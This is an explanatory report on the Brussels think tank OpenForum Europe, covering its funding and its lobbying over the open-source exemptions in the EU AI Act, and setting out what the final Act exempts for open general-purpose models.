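# OpenForum Europe and the open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

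## What is OpenForum Europe, and who runs and funds it?

OpenForum Europe (OFE) is a not-for-profit think tank in Brussels that promotes open source software and open standards in European Union policy. It was founded in 2002 and had 14 staff at the end of 2025. The EU negotiated the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence, between 2021 and 2024, and OFE was one of the groups that argued for open source during that time. The final Act exempts some open source AI from some of its requirements. Such an exemption helps volunteers who publish code, but it may help large companies that give away their models for commercial reasons much more, so it matters who asked for it and who funded them.

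### Open source, EU lawmaking and the AI Act

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and a machine can turn into a running program. Software is open source when its developer publishes that code under a free and open-source licence, which lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it. Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, is the standard example. Open-source developers often have no contract with their users and don't know who they are. Open standards, a related cause, are public technical specifications that any company may build to. For example, they let a document from one company's program open in another's.

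AI doesn't fit this description neatly. A model consists of code and parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A developer can publish the parameters online, which is usually called open weights, and still keep the training data secret or attach a licence that forbids certain uses. People in the field disagree, sometimes bitterly, over whether such a model should be called open source.

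The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each draft amendments. Negotiators from all three then meet behind closed doors, in a trilogue, to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council vote on. Outside groups can make their case at each stage, though the trilogue is the least transparent. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council agreed its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The trilogue produced a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

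The Act sorts AI systems (working products and applications) by how risky their uses are. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, like software that screens job applicants. Providers must test, document and monitor these systems. Lighter disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. Separate rules, which were not in the Commission's first draft, cover general-purpose AI models that can do many different tasks. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes a model is one of them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

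All of this is product law, which is written for a seller who puts a product on the market, knows what it is for and can pay for the paperwork. A student who uploads a software component to a public website is nothing like that seller. But a company with billions in revenue can upload a model to the same website under the same licence, so a rule that exempts the student also has to address the company.

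### From a British Linux campaign to EU policy

OFE began as a largely British organisation. Linux Today's *X/Open, Uniforum vets to push Open Source in the UK*, which summarised a report in the technology paper The Register, described a new body for promoting open source in the United Kingdom. The people behind it had been active in X/Open, Uniforum UK and Interforum, industry groups from the years when computer makers were trying to agree on common versions of the Unix operating system. A leaked pre-launch document included wider market take-up of open source, including Linux, among the body's aims. The founders were Graham Taylor, Basil Cousins and Robert Blatchford. Taylor had been a director at ICL, a British computer maker that is now part of Fujitsu, according to OpenForum Europe's *Team* page.

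OFE then moved from promoting Linux to arguing about policy. It joined the EU's register of lobbyists in November 2008. Its old entry, republished by the transparency site LobbyFacts, lists open standards as its primary task and standardisation, public procurement, cloud computing, intellectual property and cybersecurity as its policy areas. OpenForum Europe's *About OFE* adds digital government and internet policy. OFE also took a seat on the Commission's expert group on standards for information technology.

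Neither list of topics includes AI. The register entry does list the AI Act among the main files OFE followed in 2022, but last of seven, after files such as interoperability between public administrations, product liability and the Cyber Resilience Act (security rules for digital products). The order may not mean anything. Still, OFE seems to have come to the AI Act as a software and standards organisation that was also following several other laws.

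Laszlo Igneczi has led OFE since 1 February 2026 (OpenForum Europe, 2026). Igneczi previously spent ten years as director of the BEREC Office, the EU agency that supports Europe's telecoms regulators, and before that represented Hungary in Council working parties, chairing three of them during the Hungarian presidency of 2011. Igneczi had no part in OFE's work on the AI Act. Astor Nummelin Carlberg, who had earlier worked in the European Parliament, became executive director in 2022 and held the post for most of that work. OFE's chair is Sachiko Muto, a researcher on standardisation policy who joined in 2007 and later ran the organisation.

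### Members, supporters and money

OFE is an AISBL, a Belgian international non-profit association, and its members control it through a general assembly. OFE told the register that all its members are individual people, so no company has a vote. In December 2025 the assembly had nine members. Two, Nummelin Carlberg and the finance and operations director Sivan Pätsch, were also on OFE's payroll. The others included Muto, Taylor, a Copenhagen business professor, a lawyer who had spent nearly 35 years at IBM in Britain, and the owner of a firm that helps small companies win public contracts.

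The budget figures are old and incomplete. For 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act, OFE declared a total budget of €370,573. LobbyFacts lists two named contributions, both Commission grants, of €33,500 (SMART2019/0011) and €32,600 (SMART2019/0015), which total €66,100, or about 18% of the budget. The remaining amount, roughly €304,000, is listed under "Other" without names, so the figures don't show which companies fund OFE.

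Even the total may be incomplete. The same entry declares 9.75 full-time posts, which would leave €38,000 per post for salary, rent and events together, a low figure for Brussels. The headcount may be more recent than the budget, or some money may have passed through a second body. The register entry covers only the Belgian association, while Taylor's biography on the OFE site mentions a company, OFE Ltd, with legal and fiscal responsibility for the organisation. That biography is old, however, and still lists Taylor as chairman. OFE's letters now carry a newer register number, 324755991524-44, and OFE has hired since, so its present budget is probably larger than the 2021 figure.

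OFE's lobbying spending is not public either. It registered as an organisation that does not represent commercial interests, and since September 2021 the EU has not required such organisations to declare a lobbying budget. Its register entry lists six meetings with commissioners' staff or directors-general, held between December 2014 and February 2019 on subjects such as copyright, standards and procurement. None took place during the AI Act years. This is only weak evidence that OFE did not meet the Commission about the Act, because the Commission did not routinely publish its more junior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Nummelin Carlberg held a pass to the Parliament's buildings from March 2023 to March 2024, a period that included Parliament's vote on its position and the whole of the trilogue.

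Companies pay OFE as supporters. An older page, OpenForum Europe's *Participate*, sets out the ways in which an outsider can be attached to the organisation:

- Corporate supporters pay an annual subscription and take part in OFE's strategic discussions. The price starts at €1,000 for a small firm and depends on the company's size and the benefit it gets.
- Partners are bodies with compatible aims, such as national open source associations or consumer organisations, and take part at a similar level.
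- Fellows of the OpenForum Academy, OFE's research network, are individuals from universities and industry whom their peers appoint.
- Clients, commercial or governmental, buy a service that monitors EU policy for them and reports monthly.

OFE uses these words loosely. The same page at one point mentions "Corporate Members", though OFE has none in the legal sense, and the newer *Support OFE* page describes organisations that give money as long-term partners. A "partner" on an OFE page may therefore be an organisation that pays or one that doesn't.

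OpenForum Europe's *Supporters and partners* describes the supporters by type, as open source foundations, small European firms, global industry players and people from the open source community. The names given here come from announcements OFE has made over the years, and the full current list may well be longer. On 2 February 2024, OFE welcomed Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Matrix.org Foundation, which is behind an open messaging standard (Nummelin Carlberg, 2024, *Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation join OFE as Supporters*). *Linux Foundation Europe becomes OFE supporter* also names Sony Europe and Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing software, as supporters. The Linux company SUSE is another, and its chief technology officer said in a statement that OFE published that an open approach to AI is one of the goals SUSE and OFE share. Mozilla and Matrix.org joined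 about two months after the trilogue deal on the AI Act, so their subscriptions cannot have paid for anything OFE said before it, although OFE had worked with both for years.

OFE is probably fairly independent of any single company. Individuals hold the votes, the supporters include non-profit foundations as well as firms, and the Commission's share of the 2021 budget was modest. It is much harder to accept that OFE is independent of the open source industry as a whole. Supporters pay to take part in the discussions where OFE works out its strategy. While director, Nummelin Carlberg sat on the board of APELL, a European association of open source businesses, and Pätsch (2026), in *Become OFE's Administrative and Office Coordinator*, lists APELL among the associated organisations whose board work OFE staff help to coordinate. After leaving OFE, Nummelin Carlberg appeared in the OSPE Forum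 (2026) speaker list as SUSE's director for open source sovereignty.

None of this shows that a supporter ever dictated a position. Five of the six supporters named above (all but Sony) signed OFE's recent public letter on funding for open source. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because it would be just as likely if companies pay OFE because they already agree with it. An itemised list of contributions by year would be better evidence. Until there is one, "independent" is best read as describing OFE's legal form. In weighing its arguments on the AI Act, it is reasonable to treat OFE as an advocate with a consistent cause and supporters who gain from it.

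### The 2021 economic study

One of the two Commission grants funded OFE's best-known piece of research. The grant's reference, SMART 2019/0011, appears on the cover of *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence*, the report that Blind, Böhm and colleagues (2021) wrote for the Commission. The register lists the money as a grant, but OpenForum Europe's *Announcing the upcoming study on the impact of open source software and* describes a contract that OFE won jointly with Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute. The €33,500 is probably one instalment, since the register figure covers a single year and Fraunhofer ISI's *Impact Open Source* dates the project from December 2019 to January 2021.

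OpenForum Europe's *Accelerating the EU economy* estimates that open source software contributed between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU's GDP in 2018, when the EU still had 28 members, including the United Kingdom. To produce this estimate, the researchers measured activity on GitHub, the website where much of the world's open source development happens. They counted commits (recorded changes to a program's code) and contributors for each country and year.

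They then ran regressions to see how these counts move with national economic figures. For GDP and exports they used dynamic ordinary least squares, which estimates the long-run relation between series that grow together over time. For labour productivity, start-ups and employment they used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself in other years and so remove lasting differences between, say, Sweden and Greece. Separately, they calculated what the code would have cost to write by multiplying the estimated working time behind the commits by programmers' pay. They used case studies and a survey for the rest.

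The study also forecasts that 10% more contributions to open source code would add 0.4% to 0.6% to EU GDP each year and bring more than 600 additional technology start-ups, a forecast OFE and others have often quoted. The GDP of the 28 member states in 2018 was about €15.9 trillion, and 0.4% to 0.6% of that is €64 billion to €95 billion, almost exactly the range given for open source's whole contribution. Both figures seem to come from the same regression coefficient. If so, that range measures the GDP associated with a 10% increase in contributions, and the total value to Europe of the open source it uses is a different quantity that may be far larger.

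Countries with a strong software industry are likely to have both more commits and faster growth, and neither statistical method fully separates the effect of open source from the effect of having many good programmers. GitHub also hosts only part of the world's open source code. And open source code is free to use in any country. A Portuguese bank that runs on Linux benefits even if nobody in Portugal contributed to it, so counting commits by country measures where people write code but is a poor measure of where others benefit. The direction of the finding is plausible, but the range of €65–95 billion is more precise than the method can justify.

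Blind, an economist at Fraunhofer ISI, produced the economic results, not OFE. But at least three of the seven authors (Muto, Pätsch and Paula Grzegorzewska) worked for OFE, and the report also includes a section on open source and "transparent, unbiased AI" and a long chapter of policy recommendations. Blind and colleagues finished the manuscript in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In effect, the Commission paid an advocate of open source to help advise it on open source. According to the legal notice, the views are the authors' alone and the Commission does not guarantee the data. OFE described the report as the intended "reference study" for policy in the years ahead.

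### The Summit and current work

OFE has also held the EU Open Source Policy Summit every year since 2015. The first was a workshop for a handful of people, and by 2022 about 600 took part. According to OpenForum Europe's *EU Open Source Policy Summit* (2025), a page last updated in September 2026, the summit is a one-day event in Brussels, held alongside the large developer conference FOSDEM. People attend in person by invitation, and others can follow online. The guests are Commission officials from the departments for digital policy, industry, informatics, budget and competition, members of the European Parliament, companies and public administrations. Participants can choose on the registration form whether to receive news from "partners and sponsors", so the event has sponsors, but OFE does not name them in its account of the 2026 edition.

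That edition, on 30 January 2026, had the theme "Digital Sovereignty Runs on Open Source". OpenForum Europe's *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2026 key learnings and takeaways* (2026) records a keynote by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The acting head of the Commission's Cloud and Software unit, which had commissioned the 2021 study, also spoke. The timing was good for OFE because a Commission consultation that would feed into a new open source strategy closed four days later. Such access means that the officials who draft digital policy know OFE's staff and hear its case at least once a year, though it doesn't prove influence over any particular law.

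The next Summit, on 29 January 2027, has the theme "Turning EU Open Source ambitions into reality". It follows the publication of the EU Open Source Strategy, which OFE wants the Commission to back with public procurement, maintenance funding and support for open hardware. OFE has also proposed an EU Sovereign Tech Fund to pay for maintaining open source software that Europe depends on. OpenForum Europe (2025) published a feasibility study for the fund in July 2025 and launched a public letter supporting it that October. By May 2026 the letter had 50 signatories, including OFE. OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) put the minimum funding at €350 million over seven years.

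AI is not one of the three priorities for the 2027 Summit, but OFE still addresses it. *From Brussels to Dublin* (Thébert, 2026) describes an October 2026 OFE event on how smaller member states could use open source AI, held while Ireland was preparing for the next phases of the AI Act.

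## What did OpenForum Europe ask for while the AI Act was negotiated?

OFE's only known request during the AI Act negotiations came in April 2023, when it joined seven other organisations in a letter asking Parliament to delete one sentence from a draft exemption for open source AI. No consultation response or position paper on the Act from OFE alone has been found, though the Commission's register of public feedback may contain one. OFE did far more on the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU was negotiating at the same time. The dispute over that act was about wording that also appeared, almost unchanged, in Parliament's draft of the AI Act.

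### The first drafts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no provision on open source and had little need for one, because it regulated uses of AI. A model published online would have stayed outside the law until somebody built it into a high-risk system. Suppliers of components, including pre-trained models, were expected only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the company that built the system.

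General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no particular use until someone gives them one. The Council's drafts therefore covered them by name, "including as open source software". In an August 2022 post for the American think tank Brookings, Alex Engler argued that the resulting legal liability would undermine the development of open models. The argument over open source in the Act goes back to that post, according to *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*, an analysis by Open Future, a European think tank that works on shared digital resources. A broad coalition of civil society groups, by contrast, wanted the law to cover general-purpose models, with meaningful duties.

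The position the Council adopted in December 2022 made exceptions for research, small and medium-sized firms, and providers that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses, but not for open source as such. OFE does not appear to have responded publicly to either text.

### A question in the Legal Affairs Committee

By then Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which was advising the two committees in charge of the Act, had already backed an exemption. On 5 September 2022 it approved an opinion by the German conservative Axel Voss by 17 votes to one, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The opinion left open source AI systems outside the Act until someone put them into service or made them available for payment. Selling technical support for a system also counted as payment, according to Open Future's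 *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022). Once a system came under the Act, most of the duties fell on whoever had put it into service, not on its original developers.

In a recital, the committee justified this with "research by the European Commission" that put open source's contribution to EU GDP at €65–95 billion. The figure comes from the 2021 study that OFE helped write.

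Jordan Maris says the exemption began with Maris's own work as a parliamentary adviser. According to Open Source Initiative's *Jordan Maris joins OSI* (2024), Maris worked for members of Parliament for three years, on the AI Act among other laws, before becoming policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software. In a forum discussion of OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Maris claimed to have been "responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI". In *Why Europe needs the OSAID* (2025), a talk at a developer conference, Maris described being a young adviser who "made the terrible mistake" of asking about open source as negotiations were drawing to a close, before ChatGPT existed. The joke was partly serious, because Maris thinks the drafters worded the exemption too loosely.

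ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so the story fits the committee's September opinion much better than anything Parliament wrote in 2023. Maris also wrote for the website of Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal on that committee (*Posts by Jordan Maris*). The story is still one person's recollection. A letter published by the Open Source Initiative (2025) also says Parliament added the exemption, but Maris works there, so the letter is hardly independent confirmation. Maris doesn't credit the idea to any outside group, though one may still have played a part. The GDP figure shows that the drafters had at least come across the study's headline result.

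GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, was soon pushing for the exemption in public. GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper published in October, called parts of the committee's text encouraging and proposed amendments. One of them would have narrowed the exemption by bringing open source in high-risk systems under the Act even when nobody paid for it. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, spoke at OFE's Summit on 3 February 2023. In the speech, published as GitHub's *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023), he said that open source developers should be exempt and that the burden should fall on "entities shipping products". He also quoted the €95 billion figure and credited it to OFE. OFE is not known to have put its own name to any request before then.

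### The letter of April 2023

By 23 March Parliament's negotiators had rewritten the exemption to cover "free and open source AI components", meaning software, models and data under a free and open-source licence. The Act would not apply to a component unless a provider put it on the market or into service as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited system, or a system with disclosure duties, such as a chatbot. Collaborating on components, or uploading them to an open repository, would not count as putting them on the market. Developers would not have to help a company that built their components into a high-risk product. The recital repeated the €65–95 billion figure.

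The article's last sentence withdrew much of the exemption, which "should not apply to fundamental general purpose AI models as described in Art 28b". Article 28b set out new duties for the makers of such models.

The letter, dated 14 April 2023, went to four members of Parliament working on the Act, including its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) lists the signers. Besides OFE and Open Future they were GitHub; Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models; EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains language models; LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that publishes image datasets; Wikimedia; and Creative Commons. In the full text, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, they counted three categories of open source AI that the draft left unprotected:

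- all systems deployed commercially;
- all systems put into service that were high-risk, banned or subject to disclosure duties;
- all general-purpose systems.

The signers called much of this "well-reasoned". They objected only to the third category and asked Parliament to strike the sentence that created it.

The first category is hard to find in the draft. The article removed protection from components in risky systems, whether or not anyone sold them, and had no separate exclusion for commercial components. The signers probably inferred one from the recital, which described what counts as commercial activity. This made little difference, because the Act put few duties on low-risk systems anyway.

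An exemption that covers only low-risk systems frees developers from very little. The new requirements for people who publish models were in Article 28b, and without the exemption's final sentence, an openly licensed model would have avoided them unless someone sold it or built it into a risky system. The signers argued from the position of non-profits, writing that EleutherAI would have to spend its time on conformity assessment although it releases models for study and doesn't deploy them. They added that open models let academics and regulators look for bias and security problems, and that open development offered Europe a way to stop depending on large companies in two countries. But the change they wanted had no size limit, so a very large company that gave a model away could also have claimed the exemption, as long as its reasons did not count as commercial.

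OFE was probably not the letter's main author. The letter describes the work of EleutherAI, LAION and Hugging Face at some length and mentions OFE only in the list of signatures. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* presents the letter as part of the company's own lobbying with a coalition.

### Would EleutherAI have faced 2,500 registrations?

The letter's signers wrote that EleutherAI, in a recent project, had released 154 models for each of 16 model architectures, which under Article 28b would mean "nearly 2500 registrations in the EU database". The arithmetic is right (154 × 16 = 2,464), but the signers misdescribed what they were multiplying.

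The project is Pythia, a set of language models built for research into how such models learn. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on a large public text collection and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. The two versions of each size have identical architectures, so there are eight architectures at most. The 154 items per model are checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during a single training run. The researchers saved one before training began, ten in the first 512 steps and one every thousand steps after that. Sixteen of the 2,464 "models" are therefore untrained sets of starting values.

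A checkpoint runs as a model, and the draft article on exemptions didn't settle whether each one would need its own entry, so 2,464 entries is a conceivable worst case. A sensible regulator would have asked for 16 registrations, or perhaps one for the whole suite. The signers would have done better to argue that even 16 sets of paperwork are a lot for a small non-profit that earns nothing from the models. Three months later, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* made the same point but described the 154 items more accurately, as "intermediate checkpoints".

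### Parliament's answer, and a paper without OFE

Parliament's lead committees kept the exclusion in the report they adopted on 11 May 2023, though it now referred to "foundation models". Article 28b expressly applied to models under free and open-source licences. The full Parliament confirmed the committees' text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

Open source groups disagreed about how much they had won. In its press release on the vote, *EU* (2023), the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which had campaigned separately, described the exemption for non-profits and very small projects as far-reaching. Paul Keller of Open Future was much more pessimistic in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023). Because the exemption excluded foundation models and any system that interacts directly with people, Keller doubted that it covered anything except parts that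 don't work on their own. His reading is more convincing for AI developers because he considered what was left to exempt, while FSFE looked mainly at who qualified. A recital still provided that uploading a component to an open repository did not put it on the market, so someone who only published a foundation model could argue that Article 28b never applied. That argument is weak because it relies on a recital against an article that explicitly names open source models.

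On 26 July 2023 six of the letter's eight signers published a longer paper for the trilogue. It made five requests:

1. Define "AI component", which Parliament had used without a definition.
2. Make clear that developing open source components together and publishing them in repositories does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Set up an AI Office that works with open source developers.
4. Let researchers test systems in real-world conditions on a limited scale, for instance through public demos.
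5. Make the duties on foundation models proportionate.

The fifth request was the important one. The coalition identified the duties in Article 28b that a volunteer project could not meet. A quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law. Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure the energy used in training, and open projects usually borrow their clusters. A loose group of volunteers cannot promise to keep documents for ten years, and EleutherAI itself had no legal form for almost three years. The coalition proposed two tiers instead. All foundation models on the market or in service would have to meet basic requirements on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency. The remaining duties would apply only to models deployed commercially or above a threshold set by the AI Office.

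This position was more modest than the April letter's. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) stresses that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open source foundation models. Taken literally, though, the requests would have imposed no duties on a foundation model that its developer only uploaded to a repository. Under the second request, uploading a model would not put it on the market, and under the fifth, the basic requirements applied only to models on the market or in service.

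OFE and Wikimedia are the two April signers not named on the paper. GitHub's account of the coalition lists the same six organisations, and there is no sign that OFE endorsed the paper in some other way. The two-tier proposal came from those six. OFE may have agreed with all of it, but its own recorded position remained the request to delete the sentence.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

OFE was much more outspoken about the Cyber Resilience Act than about the AI Act. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act exempted free and open source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". But it described commercial activity broadly, as something that might include charging for the software or for technical support, offering a platform through which the maker earns money from other services, or using personal data for most purposes other than improving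 the software.

Open source projects often mix paid and unpaid work in ways that fit this test poorly. A volunteer may sell a few hours of support or collect a reward for finding a bug, and a company may pay its staff to improve a program it doesn't own. If any of that made the software commercial, its publisher could have to meet all of a manufacturer's duties and risk a fine.

OpenForum Europe's *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023), a response to the Commission dated 23 January 2023, had the support of the OSI, the Eclipse Foundation and three business associations. In it, OFE asked for the Cyber Resilience Act's open-source exemption to be in a binding article and not just a recital. It asked the Commission to stop tying the exemption to "research and innovation", which a court might read narrowly, and suggested avoiding the word "commercial" altogether. OFE also offered alternatives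 to the whole scheme, such as making compliance an optional seal of quality that public authorities could require when they buy software. It also warned that security fixes from outside Europe might become unavailable in the EU if their developers saw no reason to comply.

The AI Act draft of 23 March used the same test almost word for word, including support services, the platform and personal data. It added an exception for sales between micro-enterprises and the protection for open repositories. In January OFE had told the Commission that this kind of test could defeat the purpose of an exemption, but the letter it signed in April did not object to it. OFE has not publicly explained the difference. The test mattered less in the AI Act, where a component that counted as commercial still had few duties unless it was part of a risky system. The signers also had only 12 days before the committee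 vote, then planned for 26 April, and may have preferred to focus on one sentence.

Negotiators settled the Cyber Resilience Act at the end of November 2023. Under the agreed text, supplying open source software that its manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity, regardless of who paid for its development. This kept the word "commercial", which OFE had wanted to avoid, but tied it to the narrower question of whether the maker earns money from the software. The law also created a category of "open-source software stewards", which the European Commission describes as legal persons that give sustained support to the development of such software. Stewards, typically foundations that look after programs used in commercial products, have lighter duties than manufacturers. In its press release of 4 December, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023), OFE welcomed the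 wording on monetisation as a "crucial clarification". It didn't mention the stewards, and it warned that businesses which earn money from open source still faced a regulatory challenge.

### The December deal

The AI Act deal followed within days. No OFE statement on the AI Act from the trilogue has turned up. The negotiators extended the open source exemption to some of the duties on general-purpose models, which Parliament had refused to do in June. This partly met the April request but did not please every signatory of the letter. After parts of the agreed text became public, Alek Tarkowski of Open Future said it was a problem that open source models would be exempt from transparency obligations.

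## What does the final Act exempt, and how does it compare with the demands?

The final Act has four open source exemptions. Two of them, for general-purpose models, free the publisher of an open model from three duties but leave the others in place. Neither applies to models with systemic risk. The other two exemptions, for AI systems and components, help developers less than their wording suggests. OFE and its co-signers asked in April 2023 for open general-purpose models to get the same exemption as any other open component, so they got part of what they wanted.

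### AI systems and components

Article 2(12), which looks like the most generous exemption, exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or have disclosure duties under Article 50, as chatbots and image generators do. That leaves systems such as spam filters and video games. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, concludes that the exemption is "not relevant" to these systems because they have no obligations anyway.

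Article 4 originally required everyone who provides or deploys an AI system to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but developers of exempt open source systems did not have this duty. If a provider judges that its system poses no significant risk despite working in a listed high-risk area, such as recruitment, it normally has to document that judgement and register the system. Read literally, Article 2(12) also exempts open source developers from both steps, though a regulator could argue that without a documented judgement nobody can tell whether the exemption applies.

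Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its parts, so that the company gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. The paragraph exempts people who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, because nobody could make such agreements with the developers of every open source library in a modern program. Recital 89 only encourages these suppliers to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

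This exemption also excludes general-purpose models. Taken literally, the Act requires anyone who posts such a model online to have a written agreement with every company that builds it into a high-risk system, including companies they have never heard of. This seems unworkable for a model anyone can download. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which may resolve the problem.

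### General-purpose models

Article 53(1) gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, and Article 54 adds another for providers based outside the EU. The provider of an open model escapes three of these five:

- writing technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities to see on request;
- giving information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
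- appointing an authorised representative in the EU.

The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices by rights holders who don't want their work mined for data. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model, and it still has a general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

Article 53(2), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets two conditions for the exemption. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, but can keep the training data secret. Recital 104, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the copyright policy and the summary are still required because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training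 data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

That reasoning is sound, but it also applies to part of what the Act does exempt. Published weights don't reveal how a developer tested a model or what the results were, which the technical documentation would have covered. The exemption from informing other companies is smaller than it looks, because to qualify, a provider must publish at least the model's capabilities, its limitations, the types of input and output it handles, and any technical instructions others need to build it into a system.

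The most capable open models, those classed as posing systemic risk, get none of these exemptions. Their extra duties are mostly about safety. Under Article 55, their providers must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The case for exempting open models is that their publishers have already disclosed much of what the paperwork would contain, which is a weak argument here because publishing the weights fulfils none of these safety duties. Publishing also means that a developer who later finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

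A model above the threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to belong in the category. Its provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can put a model there by its own decision. Osborne cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 25 models above the threshold in February 2025, and there are surely many more now.

### Which licences count, and what about money?

Recital 102 follows the usual definition of a free and open-source licence, and lets the licence require users to credit the original provider and use comparable terms if they pass the model on. Recital 103 adds that components offered for a price, or "otherwise monetised", should not benefit from the exemptions. Uploading a component to an open repository doesn't count as monetising it.

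The AI Act puts its open-source exemptions in binding articles, as OFE had wanted for the Cyber Resilience Act, but the restriction on charging money appears only in the recital. This is better for developers than the reverse, because a company that lost its exemption for charging could argue in court that the recital is not binding. In practice, however, the Commission applies the recital as a condition.

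The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which came out on 18 July 2025, interpret both conditions in detail. They are not binding law, but the Commission also enforces the rules on models, so its reading matters. A licence fails if it does any of the following:

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
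- requires an extra licence once a user's own service passes a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The guidelines are less clear about restrictions meant to prevent harm. One paragraph allows no limits on use except requirements to credit the author and to pass the model on only under comparable terms. A later paragraph lets a licensor restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. OSI's definition of open source forbids restrictions on any field of use, so a licence could meet the Commission's guidelines but not OSI's definition.

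The guidelines treat a model as monetised if commercial users have to pay, if users must buy support to get access, or if the provider offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Requiring users' personal data in exchange for the model also counts, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Selling optional services does not count as monetisation, even if they include premium versions with more features. The provider's size makes no difference below the systemic-risk category, so even a very large company can give a model away, sell optional extras and keep the exemption.

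### One model under two licences, and a larger one

Suppose a small Canadian non-profit trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 2.1 × 10^23 operations. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model as 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, images or audio. The non-profit's model meets both conditions, so the rules on general-purpose models apply.

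If a developer uploads its model under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, with instructions and a description of the architecture, it is exempt from three of the duties. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. If it also runs a public chatbot on the model, it must tell people that they are talking to a machine, because Article 50 also applies to open source systems.

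If the non-profit releases the same model under a licence that forbids commercial use, it loses all three exemptions, even though anyone can still download the files. It then has to write both sets of documentation and find a representative in the EU. It might have kept the exemptions if the licence had only a narrow restriction, such as a ban on use in weapons development.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Its provider has every duty in the table, even if the model is released under Apache 2.0. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also notify the Commission while the model is still in development.

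| Duty | 7 billion parameters, Apache 2.0 | 7 billion parameters, non-commercial licence | 400 billion parameters, Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
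| Notification, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

Most people who adapt somebody else's model take on no duties by doing so. Under the guidelines, they become providers of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that would be 7 × 10^22 operations, far beyond a hobbyist's means. Even then, the duties would cover only the modification.

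The models behind the April 2023 letter's warning of nearly 2,500 registrations are probably not general-purpose models under the Commission's indicative threshold. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 2.2 × 10^22 operations by the same arithmetic, which is about a fifth of the threshold.

### What became of the April 2023 request

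Deleting the sentence that the signers objected to would have had several effects, and the final Act provides only some of them.

| Point in the letter or draft | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt ordinary open general-purpose models from the new duties on model makers | Three duties lifted; copyright policy and training summary remain | Met in part |
| Exempt the most capable open models as well | All duties apply to models with systemic risk | Refused |
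| Spare publishers of open general-purpose models from helping companies that build high-risk systems | Article 25(4) exempts open components "other than general-purpose AI models" | Refused |
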